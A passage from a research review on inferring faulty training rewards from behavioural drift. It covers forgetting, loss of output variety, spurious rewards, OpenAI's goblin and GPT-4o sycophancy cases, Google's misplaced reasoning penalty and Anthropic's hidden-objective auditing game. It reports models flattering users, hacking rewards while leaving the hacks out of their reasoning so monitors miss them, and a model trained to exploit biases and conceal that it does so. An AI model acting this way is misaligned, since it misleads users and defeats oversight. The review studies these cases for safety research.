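| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model, while reinforcement learning used the model's own answers, written during training. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the team removed those differences one at a time. Training without the KL penalty gave a similar balance of gains and losses, except for the Llama models on instruction following. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that lacks GRPO's comparison between answers to the same prompt, learned less but still forgot little in most cases.

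How recently a model wrote its training answers also affected how much it forgot. SFT on a model's own correct answers caused a great deal of forgetting when all the answers were written before training began, but little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. In a different comparison with a compatible result, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning caused little forgetting even when it ignored wrong answers, while a method that learned from fixed pairs of right and wrong answers caused about as much as SFT.

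That last comparison matters for DPO, which also trains on fixed pairs, often written by other models, as Olmo's were. Forgetting after a DPO stage is therefore probably weaker evidence about the preferences than the same amount of forgetting after reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. But training on the model's own answers doesn't always prevent forgetting. InstructGPT's RLHF stage used such answers and still made the model worse at reading comprehension. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

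The two teams disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across their models, methods and tasks. After training on general knowledge, a 1-billion-parameter Llama had a divergence of 39 and lost 34.6 points if it learned from its own initial answers, but had a divergence of 48 and lost only 28.9 points if it learned from the bigger model's answers. After training on arithmetic puzzles, it had a divergence of about 800 and lost only 25.3 points. The team estimated these divergences from just 100 examples, and divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, since an answer's KL divergence adds up over its tokens.

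Even so, reinforcement learning had the smallest divergence and the smallest loss on every task. A comparison between two rewards should therefore match the models on KL divergence, measured on the same prompts. Otherwise, the reward that moved its model further will tend to look more harmful. Matching makes the comparison fairer but can't remove every effect of distance, because two models with the same KL divergence can still have forgotten different amounts for reasons nobody yet understands.

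### Imitation of narrow data

Karouzos and colleagues separated the training stages more thoroughly than any earlier study of output variety. They compared 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and contested questions. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers varied in meaning.

The checkpoints form three lineages, all trained from one base model. The Think models learned to reason before answering from about 2.3 million examples written by only two teacher models. The Instruct models answer directly and learned from a wider mix of sources. Both went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR. The table gives each stage's effect on variety as a percentage of the base model's variety.

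| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety in both full pipelines came from imitation, before any reward was applied. DPO had only a small effect on the Think models, but they had little variety left to lose by then, so this doesn't show that its preference data were harmless. DPO removed far more variety from the Instruct models, which still had some. Someone who measured only the DPO stage could therefore reach opposite conclusions about similar preference data, depending on whether they examined the Think or the Instruct models.

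The Instruct model's SFT started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so it raised variety from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. This suggests that broader data can restore variety, but the two SFT datasets can't be compared directly because they were applied to different starting models.

The 93% for RL-Zero should also be read with caution, since those models may have kept their variety partly because training had changed them little. Reinforcement learning had barely affected how well they did on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They were right between 50% and 61% of the time, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. A reward for correct answers can narrow a model a great deal, since on the same problems RLVR removed variety from the Instruct model equal to 37% of the base model's.

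Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. On six tasks with checkable answers, the researchers measured variety among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If variety falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among the correct ones, then 60% of the fall is real narrowing, and the rest comes from removing errors. Real narrowing made up 83% of the fall for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% on one coding test and under 10% on another. An overall fall in variety can therefore be mostly narrowing on one task and mostly error removal on another, and a reward that only removed errors could cause a large fall.

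The researchers also checked whether the Think models' answers had lost variety because the models reason before answering. Suppressing the reasoning made the answers less accurate but didn't restore variety on most tasks, although stories became slightly more varied.

The pattern across stages also appears with another measure of variety. In *I've Seen How This Goes*, Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) measured how predictable each answer became to a base model when it was given the other answers. On the older Olmo 2, their variety score fell after SFT, again after DPO and again after RLVR.

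Imitation doesn't have to narrow a model, though. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four chat models on real people's answers to social surveys. Before training, three of them were clearly more repetitive than the people, with two sampled answers matching 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as two people's answers. With enough data, all four came close to the human level. SFT moves a model towards the variety of its examples, so having two similar teachers is a plausible reason the Think models lost so much variety.

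### A lighthouse keeper called Elias

The lighthouse stories from the section on variety show how hard it can be to separate the influence of imitation from that of preferences. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They asked the models only for a story. About half the stories had a lighthouse, and 88.3% had at least one of 11 stock words, such as "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

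Only Olmo's training data are public, so the researchers searched those. They found 78,958 stories in its post-training data, and 3,053 of them (just under 4%) contained a stock word. The name Elias appeared 2.7 times per million words in a collection of recent novels, 52.7 times in the post-training stories and 2,428 times in the stories the four models wrote. The post-training data are therefore the most likely source, but a model that copied them in proportion would use the stock words far less often, so something amplified the pattern.

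The preference data may have caused some of the drift. Stock words appeared in 3.0% of the SFT stories, 8.0% of the DPO stories and 10.9% of the reinforcement-learning stories. But the count for preference pairs covers only the chosen answers, and DPO favours a word only if it is more common in those than in the rejected ones. Comparing the two would be a simple next step.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest, but haven't tested, that training may steer models away from the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the post-training stories, leaving the safest stories as the default. Another possible explanation is that much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction, presumably written for people who asked for particular characters, so it may have little influence on what a model does when someone just asks for a story. Retraining Olmo without the 3,053 stories would show whether they are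 necessary for the pattern, and retraining it without the preference stage would show whether that stage amplified it.

### Learning facts the model didn't know

SFT can also cause factual errors when its examples contain facts that are new to the model. To isolate this effect, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* trained models on 8,000 questions they reliably answered correctly and 8,000 they never did, then tested them on other facts they had known before.

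A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model quickly learned the question format, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the unfamiliar facts. In a control that left out the unfamiliar facts but was otherwise the same, accuracy stayed at about 96%. So the loss came from learning the new facts rather than from learning the question format.

New facts seem to interfere mainly with old facts about similar-sounding things. New facts about invented places with realistic names caused heavy forgetting, but up to a million facts about things with random identifiers for names caused almost none. If models forgot because they ran out of room, or because they learned to answer whether or not they knew the answer, both sets of facts should have caused forgetting.

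Penalizing the model for moving away from the answers of a copy saved early in training reduced forgetting, which supports the link between forgetting and distance. This penalty is much like the KL penalty in RLHF. With it, the model learned almost as many new facts, but its accuracy on the old ones fell by about 2 points instead of 15.

The effect is smaller with ordinary chat data. After training on 15,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level in any run, but only 2.6 points below the base model's. Even a modest loss like this would show up when comparing a base model with a chat model, and an observer without the post-SFT checkpoint could easily attribute it to the reward.

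### When random rewards change a model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found drift that looked purposeful under a reward that favoured no behaviour. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with GRPO for 300 steps, varying the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems.

| What earned a point | Gain in accuracy, points |
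|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers were ones the model often gave. That run used only the problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, while the other runs used the full set.

The model often worked through a problem by writing Python code, although it had no way to run the code. The share of answers with code rose from 65% to about 90% or more under each of the spurious rewards. Someone who compared the model before and after training with coin tosses as the reward would probably conclude that the reward favoured code. A reconstruction from log ratios would give the same misleading result.

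Code was a plausible reason for the better scores, since answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and the others 28.0%, but it can't be the whole reason. If every answer had contained code, and such answers had stayed as accurate as before, accuracy would have risen 11.5 points to 60.9%, little more than half the gain from rewards assigned by coin toss.

The covariance rule predicts no systematic change when a coin toss sets the reward, because the reward then has no covariance with any feature of an answer. In a 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the observed change to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%. A token at 85% would have to pass 100% to reach its limit, so clipping never stops it from rising. Clipping therefore holds back rare tokens more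 than common ones, so even random rewards can strengthen what the model already tends to do.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from clipping is too small to explain the gains. It attributes the gains instead to the strength of the starting model, since a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer of them rewarded by chance.

A third explanation is that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve memorised answers instead of reasoning. The original results partly support this. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a competition for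 school students, random and wrong rewards added about 10 points. On the 2025 problems, written after the models' training data ended, the rewards that didn't use correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that many reported gains from reinforcement learning are measured against baselines that are too low. A few worked examples in the prompt can raise a model's score without any training, so they argue that a trained model should at least beat the untrained model given such examples. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was very sensitive to prompts, and that even an irrelevant prompt could sometimes raise its score a lot. Some of the gain may therefore have come from ability the model already had but didn't show with the standard prompt.

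Memorisation can't account for the newest results. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of Olmo 2, one from the end of the main pretraining and one from shortly into the next phase, which used more carefully chosen data. Both checkpoints were trained on exactly the same answers and random rewards, in 16 runs each.

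| Answers written by | Checkpoint trained | Accuracy before | Average gain, points | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more in both cases, so the difference must come from the model, not the answers or the rewards. The prompt mattered as well. In another experiment, random tokens replaced the maths questions. One model went from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% when the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but stayed between 14.5% and 23% without it. The instruction alone seems to have triggered useful habits, which training then sometimes strengthened.

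Picking the best of 16 runs by accuracy overstates what random rewards can do, because it uses the correct answers, which the rewards left out. The average gains are a fairer measure, and they are much smaller.

The cause of the original result is still unsettled, and more than one explanation may be partly right. Some drift comes from the starting model's habits and would appear under almost any reward. This effect varies a lot between models. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, spurious rewards usually did little for Llama and Olmo 2 models or made them worse, while correct rewards helped. A change under one reward is therefore poor evidence about that reward until someone has checked how the same model changes under a random one.

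### Changing only the reward

To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers would train several copies of the checkpoint from just before the reward stage, using the same prompts, algorithm and settings. One copy would get the original reward, another the same reward with the suspected preference removed or reversed, and a third a random reward. Researchers would repeat each run with several random seeds, because Mao and colleagues' runs differed so much, and compare the copies at points in training where their KL divergence from the starting checkpoint was equal.

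Existing experiments come close to this design. In the Olmo experiment, swapping the labels left the prompts and both answers unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared their edited reward models with a placebo. Shao and colleagues used the same algorithm and settings for each reward, but the rewards could still have moved the model by different amounts.

Matching the two copies on how far they moved matters more for some kinds of drift than for others. Olmo's caving rose with the original preference labels and fell with the swapped ones, and distance alone can't explain changes in opposite directions. Lost facts and lost variety are harder to interpret without matching, because both copies may lose some, and the copy that moved further will tend to lose more.

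With reinforcement learning, "the same data" can only mean the same prompts, because each copy of the model trains on answers it writes itself. The answers start to differ as soon as the rewards do. That difference is part of the reward's effect, so researchers shouldn't try to remove it.

If a faulty reward harms a model mainly by driving it far from its starting point, comparing the copies at equal KL will make the reward look harmless. Researchers should therefore also compare the copies after equal numbers of training steps. A loss that appears only at equal steps is evidence of how far the reward moved the model, while a loss that remains at equal KL is better evidence of what the reward favoured.

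## Faulty rewards that AI companies traced from changed behaviour

Unlike outsiders, the companies that train chat models have the rewards, the checkpoints, and the answers each model wrote during training. OpenAI has published two accounts of tracing an unwanted habit to a reward, and Google has published one about a misdirected penalty. In all three cases, the changed behaviour alone would not have been enough to identify the fault.

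### Goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the best-documented case. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

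A better clue came with GPT-5.4, when the words became more common again. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including one called Nerdy. Its system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the conversation) asked for a nerdy mentor who would undercut pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI reasoned that a fashion from the internet would have spread more evenly.

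That pointed to the personality but not yet to a reward, because the prompt alone might make a model mention goblins. OpenAI suspected training because the words had become more common from one release to the next. It went back to answers its models had written during reinforcement learning and used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it tended to give higher scores to answers with either word.

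The comparison was between answers to the same task, as the covariance rule requires, so it is good evidence that this reward was making the words more common. As in the hedging example, though, the reward may have favoured something that often came with the words, such as playfulness, rather than the words themselves. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly given particularly high rewards to metaphors involving creatures, but it didn't report how much higher the scores were, or whether they fell when an equally playful image replaced the goblin.

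### From one personality to the next model

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but the word "goblin" also appeared in answers without that prompt. During training, OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared with and without the prompt, and both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if "goblin" went from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the prompt, it might have gone from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without it. We would expect this if training had raised the logit of "goblin" by a similar amount in every context, because adding to a rare word's logit multiplies its probability.

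OpenAI took the parallel rise as a sign that the habit had transferred from the Nerdy training. This explanation is probably right, though a second reward that favoured creature words everywhere could produce the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy prompts would distinguish between the two explanations, but OpenAI didn't report one.

The habit then spread further because OpenAI reuses some of the answers its models write during reinforcement learning as examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Once the reward had made goblins more common in those answers, they got into the examples, and models trained on them picked up the habit. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

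OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words such as "goblin" became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. This drop is weak evidence about the reward, because removing the personality's prompt would have made these words less common whatever had caused them. The company also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data.

But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never offered the Nerdy personality, it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, so the company added an instruction to suppress it. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction was never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

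Inferring a reward from drift is difficult with GPT-5.5, because at least some of its goblin habit probably came from text that earlier models had written after training on the Nerdy reward. Comparing GPT-5.5 before and after SFT might show that it learned the habit by imitation without revealing the reward that had put goblins in the examples. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning also used the Nerdy reward, so we can't tell how much of the habit the model inherited. It also doesn't report on a model trained from the start with the repaired reward and filtered data, which would properly test the repair.

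Imitation can produce such a habit without any reward. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), which studies how fine-tuned habits carry over between contexts, uses a goblin dataset built to do this. The researchers took 10,000 user messages from an open SFT dataset and had a small Qwen model answer them as an "unapologetically nerdy" mentor who always mentions a goblin. They kept only the answers that mentioned one and used them as examples for other models to imitate.

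### What outsiders made of the goblins

Outsiders had noticed the habit before OpenAI explained it. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post written the day after the habit drew wide attention on Twitter, collects their evidence and guesses. LM Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, plotted how often successive GPT models used creature words in its own traffic and confirmed that the rate had grown. The blogger Scott Alexander guessed that a couple of human raters had really liked goblin imagery and that training had exaggerated their approval. Another guess was that the habit came from training on code, since engineers often call mysterious bugs "cursed".

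The post then describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to reproduce the habit. When asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time. In ten answers about what it would like to discuss if the subject were fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The post argues that these results are evidence against RLHF as the source, since goblins from RLHF should have shown up in such tests.

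That test was reasonable, but it measured the wrong thing. The Nerdy reward had favoured goblins as metaphors in playful answers, and a one-word answer about an animal has no room for a metaphor. LM Arena's traffic was better evidence because it consisted of ordinary requests. Alexander's guess was closer to the truth because the habit did come from a reward, although OpenAI doesn't mention any raters who liked goblins.

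Before mid-March, an outsider could have learned more by counting creature words with and without the Nerdy personality selected. This might well have revealed the link to the personality, but not whether the prompt or a reward was responsible. By the time GPT-5.5 came out, the setting was no longer available. Goblins still appeared without it, which would have looked like evidence against the right explanation.

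### Flattery

A year earlier, OpenAI had dealt with a more harmful change, and its diagnosis was less certain. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which made the model much less willing to disagree with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported outright delusions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

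In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account of 2 May said the update had combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

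A small change in how much each reward counts could have this effect. Suppose a flattering remark lowers an answer's main reward by 0.3 points and raises its reward from user ratings by 0.5. If training weights the two rewards 70 to 30, the remark lowers the total by 0.06 points. At 60 to 40, it raises the total by 0.02, so training now encourages flattery although neither reward has changed. A model's behaviour depends on the total, so we can't tell from the behaviour alone which reward was responsible.

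OpenAI's published evidence doesn't settle this either. Going back to the old version removed the new behaviour, which confirms that something in the update caused it but doesn't show which change was responsible. OpenAI says it often tests small training changes independently before combining them, so it may have had models with each change on its own. Measuring sycophancy in those models would have been a good start. But if the problem came only from the combination, OpenAI would have had to retrain the full update several times, leaving out a different change each time. OpenAI doesn't report either kind of test in its two posts.

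OpenAI's tests before launch were badly suited to catching the problem. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy. The automated test results generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data used in the new reward. If users tended to give better ratings to answers that agreed with them, a more sycophantic model would have done better in the trial as well as in training.

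Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company launched it anyway, and later admitted this was a mistake. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good.

OpenAI made the emergency change to the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, while people were still using the updated model. If the change worked as intended, the model could still disagree when told to, which suggests that the update had suppressed this behaviour rather than erased it.

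An outsider could reasonably have concluded that the new training rewarded agreement more than the old training had. They could only have guessed that user ratings were the cause, because sycophancy can have other sources. Olmo learned to cave from labels based only on which model had written an answer, and Soubki and colleagues produced sycophancy with a reward for correct arithmetic.

### Shortcuts that a model stopped mentioning

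Google's case concerns the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Developers read this text partly to catch reward hacking, which is taking a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which announces the safety work on Google's latest model, gives this as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

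Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning might have thought the penalty was working.

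The number of hacks the model openly discussed probably fell by much less than 61%. If the 26% increase is a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Openly discussed hacks would then have fallen only from 89 to 80. At the end of training, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks, presumably using fewer of the words that Google was counting.

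The reward was meant to favour solutions without shortcuts. In practice it also favoured leaving shortcuts out of the reasoning, probably because a shortcut is easier to detect when the reasoning mentions it. If so, an answer that disclosed its shortcut would get a larger penalty than one that used the same shortcut without disclosing it.

Google supported this explanation with a comparable run in which the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the fall in mentions, though it comes from a single pair of runs that may have differed in other ways. The comparison covers only mentions of hacking, so the increase in hacking itself may have had another cause. It also doesn't show whether a model that has learned not to mention its hacks would start mentioning them again once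 the penalty was removed.

An outsider who could read the full reasoning and inspect the solutions might have discovered the silent hacks, but couldn't have known that a misplaced penalty had caused them. In experiments with open models, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* found that adding a KL penalty led a model to hack while its reasoning described really solving the problem, possibly because the KL penalty penalises any text that the starting model would rarely write, including text about cheating. Silent hacking therefore doesn't reliably show that developers have penalised a model for admitting its hacks.

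### Why some diagnoses were stronger

In both of OpenAI's cases, a change in behaviour prompted the search for a cause. Google's published account starts from the training error and measures its effects. It shows what drift this kind of fault can cause, but it isn't an example of discovering a fault through drift.

The flattery drew the most public attention of the three changes but has the weakest explanation, because OpenAI published neither a comparison of reward scores nor a second training run. For the goblins, OpenAI had reward scores for answers to the same tasks, which identified one reward among many. Google had a second training run without the suspected cause, which is the closest of the three to a controlled comparison where only the reward changes.

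The goblins were also unusually easy to count. *the goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary on OpenAI's report, argues that people noticed the fault only because it appeared as a single noun that anyone could search for. Drift in calibration or formatting would be much harder to spot. The commentary also suggests that such leaks from one training condition to another are far more common than the few that become famous. That seems likely, but nobody has measured it. Companies may also be less inclined to publish cases they couldn't explain, so these successes don't show how often companies can trace a faulty reward this way.

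Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more systematic method. Trait Selection Decomposition measures how different training pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It requires information from the training run, which companies rarely share. But an outside auditor could have checked the Nerdy reward with only a sample of answers to the same tasks, with and without goblins, and the score each reward gave each answer.

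## Combining the signs, and tests where the true reward was known

OpenAI could look up reward scores for the goblins, but an outsider can't. Most of the losses described so far also have more than one possible cause. A model may be overconfident because the reward favoured confident wording, or because training pushed a good reward too hard. Those two causes should have different side effects, so an outsider who looks at several kinds of drift together might identify a fault that no single loss would reveal.

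### What each fault should change

The table shows how six possible faults relate to five kinds of drift. E marks a change that researchers found in an experiment where they controlled the reward or the preference labels. R marks a prediction based on reasoning, and a dash means there is no clear prediction.

| Fault | Calibration | Variety | Knowledge | Length | Disagreement with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
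| Favours confident wording | States too much confidence (E) | Falls a little (R) | More wrong guesses, few lost facts (R) | Slightly shorter without hedges (R) | – |
| Favours typical text | Token probabilities too high (R) | Falls, and the base model's commonest answers survive (R) | Obscure facts lose out to famous ones (R) | – | – |
| Favours length | More caveats (R) | – | More claims, so more errors (R) | Rises (E) | – |
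| Favours agreement | Confidence follows the user's claim (R) | – | First answers mostly unharmed (R) | – | Falls (E) |
| Scores only right or wrong | States too much confidence (E) | Sometimes collapses (E) | Improves on rewarded kinds of question (E) | – | Falls if hints in training are often right (E) |
| Covers few kinds of prompt | Worse on missing subjects (R) | – | Patchy losses on missing subjects (R) | – | – |

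Only seven of the thirty cells are based on experiments, and four of those are for right-or-wrong scoring, the easiest reward to set up in a laboratory. The experiments on other rewards mostly cover the obvious effect, such as longer answers from a reward that favours length. Nearly all the side effects that would make a pattern distinctive are untested.

Even the tested effects don't always appear. RLVR alone barely reduced the variety of Olmo 3's answers, for example.

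Inferring a fault in the reward from an observed change is even riskier. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model scored answers by how likely they were to be correct. The trained model's answers grew longer without any rise in reward, so longer answers alone don't show that a reward favoured length.

Even a repair can add a fault. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns training towards agreement, proposes protecting calibration with a penalty equal to the distance between the model's confidence $q$ and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is

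$$0.6(1-q) + 0.4q = 0.6 - 0.2q$$

which is smallest at $q = 1$. The penalty would therefore push the model towards complete certainty. Damani and colleagues' squared penalty avoids this problem.

### How far a sign should move the odds

Suppose an investigator thinks that a reward favoured either confident wording or length, and considers the two equally likely. By Bayes' rule, each observation changes the odds like this:

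$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{confident wording})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{length})}$$

The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Observation | If confident wording | If length | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety falls | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 |
| Variety doesn't fall | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Hedging falls | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 |
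| Hedging doesn't fall | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

Seeing variety fall raises the probability that the reward favored confident wording only from 50% to 53%, because variety usually falls under either fault. Seeing hedging fall raises it to 80%. Losses that nearly all preference training causes are therefore weak evidence, however bad they look. In this example, seeing no fall in variety would be more informative than seeing one, because it would halve the odds that the reward favored confident wording.

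If variety and hedging both fall, the odds become 4.5 to 1, or 82%. This assumes the two signs are independent once the fault is known, but they may not be, because training that pushes harder can reduce both. The assumption matters even more when signs overlap. Suppose a drop in hedging phrases and a rise in stated confidence are counted as separate signs, and each multiplies the odds by four. Together they move even odds to 16 to 1, but if they always occur together, the odds should be only 4 to 1.

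Leaving out the possibility that the reward was sound is a worse mistake. Suppose the investigator starts with 20% on each fault and 60% on a sound reward, under which hedging falls half the time. After hedging falls, confident wording has 32%, length has 8% and the sound reward still has 60%. Confident wording is now the more likely fault, but the total probability of a fault is still 40%.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for real faults, but *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimated several preferences at once from a pattern of answers. The researchers gave language models scenes in which someone asks for an opinion on, for instance, a cake, along with the number of stars out of five it deserved. The models chose one of eight descriptions, such as "not amazing". The researchers then used a statistical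 model of polite speech, borrowed from psychology, to find which weights on being informative, being kind and being seen to balance the two best explained the choices.

When the researchers told commercial models to be informative or to be kind, the weights shifted in the expected directions. They also trained open models with every combination of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training algorithms. The starting model seemed to affect the final weights more than the preference data did. A finished model's behaviour may therefore reflect its starting model more than its reward, so an investigator needs to look at how the behaviour changed during training.

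Someone with access to the reward model can estimate its preferences directly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo to label dialogues for 19 features, then fitted a reward model's scores to those labels. After training on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model scored harmless text 2.09 points higher than harmful text. It also gave eloquent text 0.81 points extra, although eloquence wasn't one of the goals. Researchers could use such estimates to check a diagnosis made from drift, but any mistakes in the labels would carry over to the estimates.

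### Four teams and 52 planted preferences

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective and had four teams search for it. The researchers first trained the model on made-up documents about 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

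The teams knew none of this. Three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only query the model and failed. The successful methods included searching the training data, examining internal features with a sparse autoencoder, and using prompts that got around the concealment.

The game tested whether people could find an objective with plenty of odd behaviour to follow up, not whether they could infer the reward from losses of calibration, variety or knowledge. An outsider with two sets of weights would also lack the training data.

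A public copy of the model shows that a model's objective can differ from the reward that produced it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same documents and then with DPO. They used a reward that counted how many of the biases an answer exploited to choose the preference pairs, and kept five biases out of those pairs. DPO made the model exploit those five more often as well.

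One of the five was a supposed preference for colour words in Spanish answers. The documents had taught the model that reward models score such words highly, and DPO had apparently taught it to do whatever reward models score highly. An increase in colour words would therefore wrongly suggest that the training reward had favoured them.

Not all the methods for exposing the objective worked as well on the Llama copy. In the original study, when researchers had the model continue a third-person description of an assistant's strange behaviour, 11.4% of the samples revealed something about the biases. On the copy, the same approach almost never worked once the model had learned to conceal its objective.

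Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for traces of the 52 biases by running the copy and the model it came from on ordinary web text. At each position, they listed the tokens whose scores had risen most in the copy, then counted which tokens were listed most often. "Kotlin", a programming language, came fifth and "chocolate" eighth. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the biases. With Spanish or multilingual text, the method also found colour words.

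This comes closer than the original game to inferring planted preferences by comparing models before and after training, and it requires only the models' output scores. But the researchers matched the tokens against a list of biases they already had, which is much easier than working out the biases from the tokens. No one could infer from "Kotlin" alone that the supposed bias was against one particular feature of the language. The tokens may also come from the documents rather than the reward, since the model trained on both.

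### AI auditors and harder targets

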